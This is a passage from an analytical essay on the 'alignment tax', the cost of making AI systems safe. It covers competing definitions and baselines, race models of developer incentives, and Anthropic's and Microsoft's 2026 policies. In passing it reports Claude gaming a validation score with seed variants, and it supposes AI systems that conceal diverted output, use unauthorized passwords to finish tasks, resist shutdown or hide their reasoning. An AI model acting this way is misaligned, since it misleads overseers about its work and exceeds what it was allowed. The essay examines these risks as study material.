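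Naming an algorithm makes the comparison much more definite. If the safe variant can search only half as far ahead, or needs people to mark twice as many plans, someone can count that as part of the alignment tax. A critic can also point to the component that has no safe replacement. But the benchmark covers only one kind of unaligned alternative. Christiano kept a few others in mind, and said this one left out plenty of details and didn't use a good method to train its generative model. Leading developers have since built on language models instead, so a team that had matched the 2018 algorithm exactly would still have had to find out how its system compared with those.

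Christiano's "unaligned" benchmark also includes human feedback. Four years later Ouyang and colleagues, with Christiano as a co-author, treated human feedback as the alignment method and measured its tax against GPT-3, which was trained without it. Both choices make sense. In 2018 Christiano was thinking about systems whose plans people could no longer follow, and human ratings wouldn't keep those safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky had made a similar distinction in 2017 between "real value alignment" and training an AI to obey orders. Still, even people who worked closely on the problem didn't always put the same technique on the same side of the comparison.

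### The best system is one nobody has built

Christiano's ideal from 2017 was an aligned AI as good as the best that anyone could build by any means. Nobody can test the best possible system, but existing systems give a lower limit on the tax. If an aligned system scores 80 and the best existing unaligned one scores 85, then the best possible system scores at least 85, and the tax is at least 5 points. Existing systems give no upper limit, because an untried design might score 95. Christiano says it is very hard to tell how uncompetitive an uncompetitive method is.

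He has also suggested getting around this by considering one research programme at a time, so that nobody needs to know which will turn out best. He would like a general recipe that turns a programme's intermediate products, such as its hardware and training algorithms, into an aligned AI that can compete with whatever the programme would have produced. Ideally, the extra effort would grow more slowly than the effort invested in the programme.

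One objection is that developers combine ideas from different programmes. Programmes A and B might each have a recipe, but a system that used the products of both might have no aligned counterpart. Researchers would then have to treat all the world's AI research as a single programme, and the original difficulty would return. Christiano replied that researchers can work on the combinations people seem most likely to use. He expects that methods for A and B will often be enough for the two combined, though some combinations will cause new problems.

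This is probably good enough for a company worried about the products it will face next year. It gives the tax relative to likely technology, which falls short of Christiano's ideal. It also can't determine the size of the tax from a failure to align one design. Even if researchers prove that nobody can align that design, the tax could still be zero, because another design might be easy to align and just as capable.

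### Removing "alignment" doesn't leave a product

A commenter on *The case for a negative alignment tax* points out that RLHF raters will probably reward both ethical and helpful behaviour unless they get more specific instructions. Suppose a rater compares two answers to a medical question, one that cites a study that doesn't exist and one that admits the model knows of no study. If the rater prefers the honest answer, the model learns to be both more honest and more accurate.

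A developer who wanted to remove the alignment from this training would have to decide whether to delete that comparison. Keeping it would make the "unaligned" product honest about medical evidence, while deleting it would make the product invent references, which hardly any customer wants.

Developers can deal with part of this by collecting separate data for each purpose, as they do when training a helpful-only model. Refusals are fairly easy to separate, since a request for help with a nerve agent is a clear case, but honesty is harder. Suppose a company has 10,000 comparisons and uses 1,000 to train refusals, 2,000 to train honesty and the rest to make the model useful. One researcher might make the unaligned version by removing only the refusal comparisons, while another also removes the honesty comparisons. They would report different taxes for the same product without either having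 made a measurement error.

The same comment suggests that RLHF's creation cost might even be negative, while its tax at run time is bound to be positive because users complain about refusals. The claim about creation cost depends on what one assumes the developer would have done otherwise. Human feedback was worth more than it cost if the developer would otherwise have sold a base model, but the ethical part was an extra expense if the developer would have collected feedback on usefulness anyway.

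### A cost disappears once everyone pays it

When OpenAI introduced InstructGPT, its customers could still use plain GPT-3, so RLHF looked like an addition to a finished product. Developers now train nearly every chatbot on some kind of feedback, and a company that skipped this training would have trouble selling its chatbot.

Suppose RLHF adds $5 million to the cost of a $100 million model. If the tax is measured against the cheapest competing model, it is $5 million while rivals don't use RLHF. Once they all adopt it, the cheapest competing model also costs $105 million and the tax falls to zero, even though every developer still spends the extra $5 million.

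A moving baseline also makes alignment look worse than it has been overall. Methods that customers like tend to spread and become part of the baseline, so they are no longer counted. The methods that still count as a tax are those that haven't spread, often because customers dislike them or they are expensive.

One could hold the baseline constant by imagining a world in which nobody had ever worked on alignment, but this requires guessing how AI would have developed there. People concerned with alignment did some of the early research on learning from human preferences. Without them, companies might have developed the same technique a year later for commercial reasons, or found another that worked as well, or sold much clumsier products for longer.

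A company setting next year's budget doesn't need this guess, because it competes with the products its rivals sell. Estimating what society has given up for alignment does require it, and those estimates are likely to vary widely.

### The two systems may do different jobs

Yudkowsky proposed on Arbital in 2017 that an aligned project takes at least 50 percent or two years longer than its rival, but the two projects build different things. The aligned project builds "an aligned advanced AI", while its rival builds "an unaligned unlimited superintelligence". Several of the delays he lists come from restricting the aligned project's AI to limited tasks. For example, its programmers might let the AI draw on every field of knowledge only for "major" goals, which people monitor, and keep it within one field for "minor" goals.

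If the careful project finished two years late with an AI that could do less, the two years would understate its disadvantage. More time might not close the gap, since the limits are part of the design. But if people only wanted the tasks the limited AI could do, counting the unlimited system's other abilities would overstate the tax.

Christiano's efficiency ratio avoids this by comparing what two systems cost for the same task, which works wherever both can do the task. Suppose a company has 100 equally expensive tasks, and the limited system can do 70 of them for 10 percent more than the unlimited one. The tax on those 70 is 10 percent, but there is no ratio for the other 30 because the limited system can't do them.

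The company could hire people for the remaining tasks, which would at least put a price on them. If people cost 20 times as much as the unlimited system, the average cost of a task is

*0.7 × 1.1 + 0.3 × 20 = 6.77*

times the rival's, a tax of 577 percent. Nearly all of it comes from tasks that a same-task comparison would have left out. But this is also a high estimate if the company would rather leave some of those tasks undone than pay people to do them.

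### An unaligned system may not work only for its user

Christiano pointed out on Arbital that an unaligned system may divert part of its output to its own ends. A test that measures total output would count the diverted part in the system's favor.

*Automated alignment runs are hard to study* reports a milder mismatch. A user asked Claude to develop an algorithm that made as few errors as possible on images it hadn't seen. Claude had to submit 20 attempts, and the user warned it against fitting them too closely to the validation set, the images used to check progress. Claude's last 13 submissions were variations of one algorithm with different random seeds, apparently in the hope of a lucky score on the validation set. The user didn't think this was a rational way to pursue the goal they had set.

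So 65 percent of the submissions probably did little for the user, even if they improved the visible score. This has several possible explanations and is not evidence that Claude had a purpose of its own. But anyone judging the work by the validation score could have thought it was going better than it was.

An obvious correction is to count only the output the user receives, excluding anything the system diverts. This lowers the unaligned system's score and can make the tax negative. It is the right measure for buyers who know how much a system diverts. But if the unaligned system concealed the diversion, it would look like the better product, and its aligned competitor would lose customers as if the tax were the whole difference in apparent output.

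Christiano compares the situation to the principal–agent problem, in which one person tries to get another to act on their behalf. An owner can sometimes get more done by giving a manager a larger share of the gains. Suppose a business makes 1 million dollars a year and its owner keeps 900,000. With a more generous bonus for the manager, the business becomes more productive and makes 1.3 million, but the owner keeps only 850,000. Christiano warns against taking the comparison too seriously, but it shows why anyone asking which option is more competitive has to specify who benefits. The larger business may well drive out the smaller one, even though the smaller one's owner earns more.

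### How aligned does the system have to be?

The definition of the tax refers to "an aligned system", which suggests that every system is either aligned or not. Owen Cotton-Barratt's safety tax functions allow for degrees because they have a separate curve for each level of risk. A reader who expects society to bear only a certain tax can also use the curves to estimate roughly how much risk society will be accepting.

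Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, derives a trade-off of this kind for a single model. The theory treats safety and an ability as two directions in the model's internal activity, and alignment training as a push of limited size. The greatest gain in safety, *S*, that goes with a change in ability, *C*, is

*S = C cos α + sin α √(B² − C²)*

where *B* is the size of the largest allowed push and α is the angle between the two directions. At 90 degrees, a push directly towards safety leaves the ability unchanged. At a larger angle it reduces the ability, and at a smaller one it improves it. For an invented example, let *B* be 1 and the angle 120 degrees, so that the two goals partly conflict:

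| Gain in safety | Loss of ability |
|---|---|
| 0.87 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.2 |
| 1.00 | 0.5 |

In this example, most of the available safety can be gained without losing any ability, because the push can avoid the direction that lowers it. The last small improvement, from 0.87 to 1.00, greatly reduces ability. A researcher who stopped at 0.87 would report no tax, and someone who used that result to predict the tax at 1.00 would be badly wrong. Real models may not behave like this, since the formula assumes that safety and ability are straight directions and that each changes in proportion to the push.

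The worry has some relevance to existing measurements. According to *Returning to ARC*, a post by a researcher who is going back to lead the Alignment Research Center, "Modern AI systems are not aligned with human intent." If so, studies of today's assistants compare two unaligned systems, one of which behaves better. They measure the tax on some improvement in behaviour, and the tax on the remaining improvement needed for alignment could be much larger.

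Researchers can handle this by stating a safety target and reporting the tax of reaching it, as *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* does. This works well for anything they can test, such as how often a model answers harmful questions. It doesn't yet help with Christiano's definition, because nobody has a test that shows whether a very capable system is trying to do what its operator wants.

### What everyone else would have done

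*Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, offers one clear way to define the alternative. It suggests comparing a developer's rate of progress with the rate it would achieve if it completely ignored the risk of its own AI doing something catastrophic. A safety measure might, for instance, reduce progress as much as slowing all the developer's staff and computers by 20 percent would.

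Such a developer probably wouldn't exist. Redwood Research notes that developers don't want AI to take over either, so self-interest alone would lead them to take some precautions. They also face pressure from employees, regulators, governments and the public. Suppose alignment adds $10 million to the cost of a system, but releasing an unaligned one would cost the company $30 million in fines and lost staff. Paying for alignment would then save the company $20 million.

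One can leave out the fines and say the tax is still 10 million, in line with Christiano's distinction between paying the tax and reducing it. This sensibly separates engineering from incentives and lets researchers compare methods without predicting the law.

The separation is harder to maintain when rivals respond to each other. Suppose alignment work takes five months. If only one developer had skipped it, that developer would have gained five months on its rivals. If every developer had skipped it, they would all have released their systems sooner, but none would have gained on the others. "Had this developer not aligned its system" could describe either case, depending on how quickly its rivals would have copied its decision.

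Competition may also influence what the developer builds. Redwood describes a well-intentioned developer that feels forced to hurry because a competitor is a year behind. Without that competitor, the developer might have built a less powerful system, or waited. An unaligned version of its current product would then be the wrong comparison, because the developer would not have built that product at all.

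### The tax of a named intervention

Much of this trouble goes away if researchers ask about one particular change instead of about alignment in general:

*tax of an intervention = performance without it − performance with it, everything else fixed*

Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes research that already has roughly this form. Researchers propose a fix for one failure and test it on a public benchmark, such as MASK for deception or HarmBench for jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards). They also check that the fix works on unfamiliar inputs and doesn't reduce the model's general ability. The alternative is the same model without the fix, so researchers don't have to imagine a company that never cared about safety.

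Epidemiologists have long argued about a similar problem. In a paper on obesity, Miguel Hernán and S. L. Taubman objected to claims about how many deaths it causes, because the number depends on how people would have lost the weight. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* gives the example of exercise and liposuction, which could bring someone to the same weight with different effects on their health. *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology* adds that the phrase "had there been no obesity" doesn't specify whether people lost fat from their waists or their hips, which also seems to matter.

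"Had there been no alignment" is vague in the same way. It could mean a model that never learned to refuse, one that never learned to follow instructions, or one whose developer switched off a filter.

*Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* (Dong, 2022) requires a well-defined intervention to have an effect that is reasonably definite in principle and that the researcher can identify from the intervention without much ambiguity. Dong's example of a failure is a trial in which patients with medium total cholesterol get less heart disease than patients with high total cholesterol. The total combines LDL, which promotes heart disease, with HDL, which protects against it. A patient could reach a medium total with low HDL and high LDL, so the trial can't show what lowering the total does in general.

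Alignment includes both instruction training and refusal training, which can push a model's usefulness in opposite directions. Two developers could do the same amount of alignment work but combine these in different proportions, and one could find a positive tax while the other finds a negative one. It therefore helps to measure the effect of each component separately.

Dong also points out that an intervention can be well defined for one effect and not for another. An accountant can work out what alignment cost the company by adding up the spending on raters and filters, because the total doesn't depend on what each dollar bought. But that total would not help predict how the work changed the model's mathematics score.

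Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causality, disagrees with Hernán and Taubman. In *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* (2018), he argues that the body responds to fat regardless of how it got there, just as a car responds to the pressure in its tyres, so scientists can define the effect of obesity by imagining a minimal change to it that alters nothing else, even if no doctor could make that change.

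One could define the effect of alignment in the same way, by imagining a change to a model's aims that left its knowledge and skills alone. Such a change might have almost no effect on the model's ability. But developers have no way to make it, so they have to pay raters, use compute, wait for months and accept the side effects of training. For a doctor studying obesity, the side effects of a diet obscure the effect of interest, whereas the expense and side effects of alignment methods are most of what people want to know about the alignment tax. Pearl's defence is persuasive for obesity, but for alignment it would define a different quantity from the tax.

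Pearl also remarks that an instruction such as "paint the wall red or blue" is only partly specified, so in general its effect is a range of values instead of one. "Leave out the alignment" is just as incomplete. For the invented company with three possible baselines, the range ran from a gain of 22 points to a loss of 3. A researcher with no good reason to prefer one baseline can report the range.

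Once researchers name the intervention, the comparison no longer depends on the best possible system, and it stays the same when rivals adopt the method. Nobody has to decide whether the method is "really" alignment. Researchers still have to say how much safety the change brings and whose benefit they are counting.

Specifying the alternative narrows the question. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* argues that if only specified interventions count, epidemiologists will end up studying interventions instead of the causes of disease. Similarly, a developer can use the tax of a filter to decide whether to keep it, but Christiano and Yudkowsky were worried about a rival that had done no alignment work at all.

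### Why named taxes don't add up to the total

Testing each safety measure separately and adding the results usually gives the wrong total. Suppose a company uses a filter and has also trained its model to refuse dangerous requests. Out of 100 harmless requests, the filter alone would block 10 and the trained model alone would refuse 8. Six of these are the same requests, so customers lose 12 answers rather than 18.

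| How the researcher measures | Tax of the filter | Tax of refusal training | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add each one to a system with neither | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Remove each one from the finished system | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Add the filter first, then the training | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Add the training first, then the filter | 4 | 8 | 12 |

Each entry for a single measure is a correct answer to a well-defined question. But only adding the measures to the model one after another gives the true total of 12, and the filter's share then depends on the order. A company that removed each measure in turn could conclude that the alignment tax is very small, while one that tested each measure on an unprotected model could conclude that the tax is too high.

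Two measures together sometimes have a larger downside than the sum of their separate downsides. For example, two checks might each add one second to every answer. Customers might hardly notice a one-second delay, but many would leave if it were two seconds.

Young finds a similar problem when one alignment method affects several abilities. The theory gives each ability a tax rate between 0 and 1, the squared overlap between its direction and the safety direction. If two reading tests each have a rate of 0.36, the sum is 0.72. But if the tests measure exactly the same ability, the rate for both together is still 0.36, since the model has only one ability to lose. For two abilities with the same overlap with safety, the formula simplifies to

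*joint rate = 2 × (rate of each) / (1 + r)*

where *r* is the overlap between the abilities themselves. At *r* = 0.5 the joint rate is 0.48. At *r* = 0, when the abilities have nothing in common, the rates do add up to 0.72. If the abilities pull slightly against each other, with *r* at −0.2, the joint rate is 0.9, which is more than the sum. Because the rates are squares, they also can't show whether safety training would harm an ability or improve it.

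Some of the total tax comes from a developer's choices about what to build and how, rather than from any particular intervention. A careful developer may reject a promising kind of AI because nobody knows how to align it, keep its code off rented computers, as Yudkowsky suggested, or never start a product that would need too much supervision. A researcher could later switch off the finished system's filters and retrain it without refusals, but its design would still reflect those limits. To estimate how much the limits added to the tax, the researcher would have to work out what the developer would otherwise have built.

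## When does the size of the tax change what developers do?

A 100-day delay or a higher price could ruin one aligned AI project and make almost no difference to another. The effect depends largely on what the developers are competing for and whether their rivals face the tax too.

### Three possible futures

Kokotajlo separated performance, cost and date partly to work out which would matter in different futures. He sketches three such futures as illustrations, but does not say he thinks they are the most likely.

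In the scenario he calls FOOM, an AI system inside one laboratory reaches a level of ability where it starts improving very rapidly while its costs fall. Whoever controls it gains a decisive advantage, so the contest is mostly to be first. A project that finishes 100 days after its rival will lose, even if its system can do twice as much for half the money.

In Gradual Economic Takeover, growth accelerates over several decades and billions of AI agents come to dominate the economy, but nobody holds most of the power. The most popular AI designs determine which values shape the future. Designs become popular by being good and cheap, and it hardly matters who was first.

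Final Conflict has the same economy, but several powerful factions spend almost a decade scheming against each other, mostly through propaganda, alliances and "cold" warfare. A poorer faction with better strategy can beat a richer one. Each faction therefore needs the most capable AI advisers it can get, and their cost matters much less.

| Scenario | Aligned system is 100 days late | Aligned system costs more | Aligned system is less capable |
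|---|---|---|---|
| FOOM | Fatal if a rival is close behind | Minor, if investors will pay | Minor, once it is good enough to take off |
| Gradual Economic Takeover | Mostly irrelevant | Loses ground | Loses ground |
| Final Conflict | Probably minor | Minor | Possibly fatal |

The same alignment method can therefore be practical in one future and useless in another. Kokotajlo's example is impact regularization, which modifies an AI so that it avoids having a big effect on the world. He suspects it would do well enough in the gradual scenario but very badly in Final Conflict, because an adviser to a world leader has to have an impact to be useful.

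The columns partly depend on each other. Kokotajlo thinks a FOOM project could cover a high cost because it would attract a lot of investment, perhaps by being nationalized. If the money or the chips didn't arrive in time, the extra cost would cause a delay, the one thing such a project can't tolerate.

Kokotajlo also raises a problem for any plan in which aligned AIs compete with unaligned ones. At least one unaligned AI will gain an advantage by being willing to cut ethical corners, and even a small advantage can add up over a long contest. If aligned systems lost 1 percent of their relative share each year, they would be down 3 percent after three years and 63 percent after a century. In a very short contest, there may be no time to align any AI. He suggests that the best hope may be something in between, where being early matters moderately.

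### Two thresholds of 10 percent

In his essay on Arbital, Christiano thought there was a good chance that society could handle a 10 percent efficiency gap between safe and unsafe systems. Leike wrote in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that even a 10 percent performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market. The two figures describe nearly the same added expense. Leike converts lost performance into extra compute, so a product with a 10 percent tax would cost about 10 percent more than its rivals. Christiano's safe system is 90 percent as efficient as an unsafe one, so it would cost about 11 percent more.

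The two judgements are compatible because Leike is talking about one seller and Christiano about society as a whole. Suppose every company sells the same service for $100 and spends $85 providing it. One company does alignment work that raises its costs by 10 percent, to $93.50. If it keeps its price, its profit falls from $15 to $6.50. If it raises its price to $108.50 to keep its $15 profit, customers can buy the same service elsewhere for $100.

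Now suppose a law makes every company do the same work. They all spend $93.50 and can all charge $108.50, so no customer has a reason to leave. People pay 8.5 percent more and probably buy a little less, but society can absorb a tax that could have ruined a company paying it alone.

Leike makes this condition explicit, saying that companies in a highly competitive market can't sustain significant alignment taxes unless someone enforces universal standards. Christiano was counting on some informal coordination or regulation. Neither thought a careful company could simply accept the tax and wait.

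Leike's threshold also depends on how easily customers can switch. He notes that switching is particularly easy for models that customers use through an API, which lets their own software send requests to the model. A customer who spends $200,000 a year on a model that is 10 percent more expensive than its rivals would save about $18,000 a year by switching. If switching takes an afternoon, the customer will probably do it. If it requires $50,000 of rewriting and testing, the customer would need almost three years to recover the cost, and prices will have changed by then.

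Which abilities the tax affects also matters. Leike's argument is about customers who care about the affected capability. If a model gets worse at translation, a translation agency has a reason to leave, but a customer who only writes code does not.

### A tax of 1,000 percent

Leike gives AI that does alignment research as an example of where a high tax is tolerable. He argues that this research shouldn't be a competition, because everyone benefits when AI is better aligned, and that researchers should share their progress freely. An AI used for this research doesn't have to compete for customers with less careful rivals, so its performance tax matters much less.

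He considers two cases. In one, each new generation of AI needs a fixed amount of alignment work. If that work would otherwise cost 1 percent as much as developing the new system, a 1,000 percent tax raises it to 11 percent. A tax that high would be absurd for a chatbot, but it is bearable here because it applies to a small part of the total cost.

Leike adds that this only works if the performance tax on the next generation isn't much higher than on the current one, because otherwise the taxes compound. Suppose each generation does the alignment research for the next, and the tax doubles every time. The research takes 11 percent of the resources needed for development in the first generation, then 21, 41 and 81 percent. For the fifth it takes 161 percent, which is more than developing the new system itself.

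In the other case, researchers need to find one solution that keeps working however capable AI becomes. Success then depends on whether humanity can raise the full cost, including the tax, before it is too late. If the research would cost $100 million without a tax and people could raise $50 billion, making it a hundred times as expensive would bring the cost to $10 billion, which is still affordable. The tax would decide the outcome only if the cost without it were close to the amount people could raise. Leike concludes that a tenfold or even hundredfold performance tax could be acceptable, depending on the numbers.

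Delay remains a problem in both cases. He says that if alignment research falls behind, people would have to slow or pause AI progress, which would be very hard to coordinate. He therefore wants researchers to start early and focus on development and time-to-deployment taxes.

The argument is convincing for a publicly funded project but weaker for a company, whose automated researchers use chips that could be improving its next product. A company that spends 11 percent of its development budget on alignment, while a rival spends nothing and copies the published results, again faces the competitive pressure that Leike was trying to avoid. The spending is still a burden, but a lighter one than a 10 percent increase in running costs, because the company can spread it over every later request.

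### How rivals split their spending

Jensen and colleagues modelled this choice between safety and performance directly. In their model, developers buy capability in the form of compute, then decide how much of that compute to use for safety instead of performance. In the 2013 race model, chance determined how capable each team was.

All the developers choose at the same time, knowing each other's circumstances. A developer's chance of winning, *q*, is its share of the total performance:

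*q = own performance / everyone's performance added together*

Winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 0. If there is a disaster, nobody gets the prize and each developer loses an amount *d*. With *σ* (sigma) as the probability that no disaster happens, a developer's expected payoff is

*σq − (1 − σ)d − cost of compute*

In the main version, any developer can cause a disaster, so *σ* is the product of their separate chances of avoiding one. In another version, only the winner can.

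The equations are too complicated to solve by hand, so Jensen and colleagues computed the equilibrium for many combinations of settings and accepted a claim if it held in every case they tried. They describe the results as robust observations about the model, not proofs.

When the developers are identical, cheaper compute makes a disaster less likely if θ is below α/β and more likely if θ is above it. Here θ is how much harder a system is to make safe as its performance rises, and α and β are how quickly safety and performance, respectively, improve with compute.

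To see why, suppose α and β are both 0.5, and the odds of avoiding a disaster are 9 to 1. Compute then gets cheaper, and a developer buys four times as much for safety and four times as much for performance. Its odds change by a factor of 4 to the power 0.5 − 0.5θ:

| θ | New odds of avoiding a disaster | As a probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 to 1 | 95% |
| 1 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 4.5 to 1 | 82% |

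A fall in the price of chips can improve or harm safety, depending on how steeply the tax rises with capability. If the tax rises steeply, making compute more expensive improves safety. In the summary *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen describes this as a reframing of the idea that slowing AI development may make it safer.

**Subsidies.** It seems obvious that a government should help the more careful developer, for instance with a discount on compute. The model shows that this can backfire, and the payoff formula gives a rough idea of why. Raising performance by 1 percent increases a developer's chance of winning by about *q*(1 − *q*) percentage points. Raising *σ* by 1 percent is worth *q* + *d* on the same scale. Dividing one by the other gives a measure of the pressure to put performance first:

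*pressure = q(1 − q) / (q + d)*

This leaves out θ, so it is only part of the full model. Here is the pressure on a careless developer, who barely minds a disaster, and on a careful one, who minds it as much as they value the prize:

| Developer's chance of winning | Careless (*d* = 0.1) | Careful (*d* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 30% | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| 70% | 0.26 | 0.12 |
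| 99% | 0.01 | 0.005 |

Suppose the two developers start out level. A subsidy that raises the careful developer's chance to 70 percent slightly lowers the pressure on it to cut corners, but leaves the careless one at 30 percent and raises the pressure on it from 0.42 to 0.53. If the careless developer gets the subsidy instead, the pressure on it falls to 0.26, and the careful one, now behind, hardly changes. Jensen and colleagues explain in words that the careless developer responds more to competition, so it may be safer to have that developer in front.

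In their results, subsidizing the developer who cares less about disasters was better in many settings and worse in others, depending on how productive spending on safety and on performance was and on who could cause a disaster.

A huge subsidy works differently. If it leaves the careless developer with a 1 percent chance of winning, the pressure on that developer falls to 0.09, because it has little left to gain except avoiding a disaster. The favoured developer has no serious rival, so it can spend freely on safety. Jensen and colleagues found that a large enough subsidy to any single developer can make the probability of a safe outcome as high as one likes. They warn against drawing conclusions about moderate subsidies from this extreme case.

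"Careful" can also mean believing that safety is hard to achieve. If only the winner can cause a disaster, and one developer thinks safety is trivially easy, it is better to subsidize the rival who takes safety seriously. When their beliefs are closer, it is again unclear which developer to subsidize.

When two developers differ in skill and safety gets moderately harder as performance rises, a subsidy does more good if it goes to the one who is better at producing performance, because a wider lead eases the competitive pressure. When safety gets much harder as performance rises, subsidizing neither developer was best in the plotted example.

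The model has one round, a fixed prize and no way for a developer to drop out. The fixed prize matters most for the result about huge subsidies, because a company that values more capable AI for its own sake, or for the revenue, would keep trying to improve performance even without a rival. There is also much less evidence that safety improves smoothly with compute than that performance does. In a summary of the work, Jensen doesn't find price changes especially promising as a policy and suggests that a discount for developers who pass a safety audit would probably work much better, because it would pay for safety directly.

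### Anthropic's pause commitment

Companies' decisions in 2026 give some evidence of how large an alignment tax they will accept. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, tied stricter safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. Anthropic was promising to accept a time-to-deployment tax of unknown length, whatever competitors did.

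Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped that promise. The policy attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this hasn't happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

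In a post explaining the new version, Anthropic (2026) gave three more specific reasons:

- Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act.
- The political climate had turned against regulation.
- The safeguards for more capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve. For example, a report from the research organisation RAND calls its highest standard for protecting model weights "currently not possible".

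Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

In the same post, Anthropic says it put an earlier set of safeguards in place on its own, "at reasonable costs". These safeguards, introduced in May 2025, included filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons. So the company accepted a tax it considered modest without waiting for its rivals, but withdrew a promise to accept one that might have been enormous. This is roughly what one would expect from Christiano's argument, though Anthropic gives no figure for either tax.

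Anthropic's remaining commitment to delay depends on its competitors. Under version 3.0, if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it will hold back its own until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. This resembles the leader in the 2013 race model, who takes as many precautions as its lead allows. Anthropic will also delay to match its competitors' safety if it has strong evidence that all those at the frontier have contained the risk. If a competitor merely adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort to do so, but not necessarily a delay.

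Neither promise to delay covers a close race against a careless rival, where the pressure to cut corners is strongest in the models. Anthropic also concedes that it often won't have enough information to tell which situation it is in. Its list of versions shows that it had revised the policy three more times by the end of May.

Critics judged the decision more harshly. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any laboratory's safety promises worthless. Each developer's willingness to accept the tax depends on believing that the others will too, so a withdrawn promise makes agreement harder even if the reasons for withdrawing it were good. We can't tell from Anthropic's reasons how large the tax of a pause would have been, since the company never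 had to bear it and had a commercial interest in avoiding it.

### Microsoft's draft code

Microsoft announced a decision in the other direction in September 2026, when it released a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*. The 37-page draft should guide the development of its models from 2027, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the code bars the models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning. A model must also fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026).

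Following that last rule means accepting a performance tax in advance. Suppose an AI agent gets 1,000 jobs and can finish 20 of them only by using a password that nobody authorized it to use. If Microsoft's model follows the code, it completes 980 jobs, and it scores 2 percent worse on a test that counts finished jobs than a rival that uses the password and completes all 1,000. But a bank might well prefer an agent that stops, in which case the rule would help sales. The tax is likely to be highest among customers who never find out how the agent finished the job.

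The draft code is weaker evidence than a product would be, because Microsoft hadn't yet used it in training and can still soften the rule if the failures turn out to be expensive.

Bishop's article also mentions that Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk were calling for slower AI development, and that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed "deliberate pacing". Earlier in the year, according to Semafor, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation. Companies might say this because they would accept a delay only if everyone shared it. They might also say it because they expect no such agreement and want credit for asking, since calling for a general slowdown commits them to very little until somebody organizes one.

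## Is "tax" the right word?

Some people who work on alignment think the word "tax" encourages companies to expect alignment to slow them down, because it implies that alignment always makes an AI system worse or more expensive. A company that expects this has a reason to want its rivals slowed down too. Other writers defend the word, or at least the idea that safety involves a trade-off.

### Bonus, dividend and negative tax

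Wiktionary defines an alignment tax as a cost, so an improvement can't count as one. Researchers who found or expected improvements needed other words. Askell and colleagues called theirs "bonuses".

Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori (2023), in *Safety without alignment*, promise a "safety dividend" from an alternative to alignment. They doubt that people agree enough about values to align an AI with those values. They rely instead on the philosopher Alan Gewirth's argument that anyone who acts with a purpose and reasons logically must respect other people's freedom and well-being as well as their own, or contradict themselves. If Gewirth is right, an AI that reasons better is both more capable and safer.

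The dividend depends on Gewirth's argument being sound and on the AI acting on its conclusion. Kornai and colleagues leave open whether reasoning should control a system's other drives, and propose testing different designs. For now, their systems would work in a sandbox where they can only prove theorems. Such a system has an enormous safety tax compared with a rival that can send emails and run programs, even if it yields a dividend later.

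*The case for a negative alignment tax*, which Cameron Berg posted on LessWrong in September 2024, uses the term "negative tax" for cases where alignment makes a system more capable. The post relies on three main pieces of evidence.

One example is RLHF, which the leading developers all use, probably because they would fall behind without it. GPT-4 is far more useful than its base model and also more aligned. But the alignment tax could be positive if the baseline were a helpful-only model instead. The post also quotes a 2022 Anthropic paper, which found that alignment training improved large models but reduced the ability of models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters.

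The post also cites o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, as strong evidence that rewarding each step of a model's reasoning improves both its answers and its safety. It points to a fourfold improvement on a test of resistance to jailbreaks. A commenter replied that OpenAI's public documentation neither confirms nor denies that o1 was trained this way. If OpenAI didn't train it this way, o1 still shows that a model can improve in both respects at once, but not that an alignment technique was responsible.

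The post also describes a survey of over a hundred grant-funded alignment researchers, about 65 percent of whom disagreed that advancing AI capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive. This is weak evidence about the tax, because someone could think the two goals are compatible and still expect an aligned system to cost 20 percent more.

On the other side, *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) cites findings that base models beat aligned ones on reasoning benchmarks, that aligned models are worse at judging how likely they are to be right, and that RLHF makes answers less varied. Less variety is a problem for a novelist who asks for twenty plots, though it may not matter to a customer who wants one good answer.

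Published methods may also make the alignment tax look smaller than it is. When Anthropic had Claude search for ways to fix alignment failures, it excluded methods that hurt the trained models' general capabilities. This is a sensible way to find methods that developers will adopt, but anyone who looked only at the successful ones would underestimate how much aligning a model usually hurts its capabilities.

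### Objections to the negative tax

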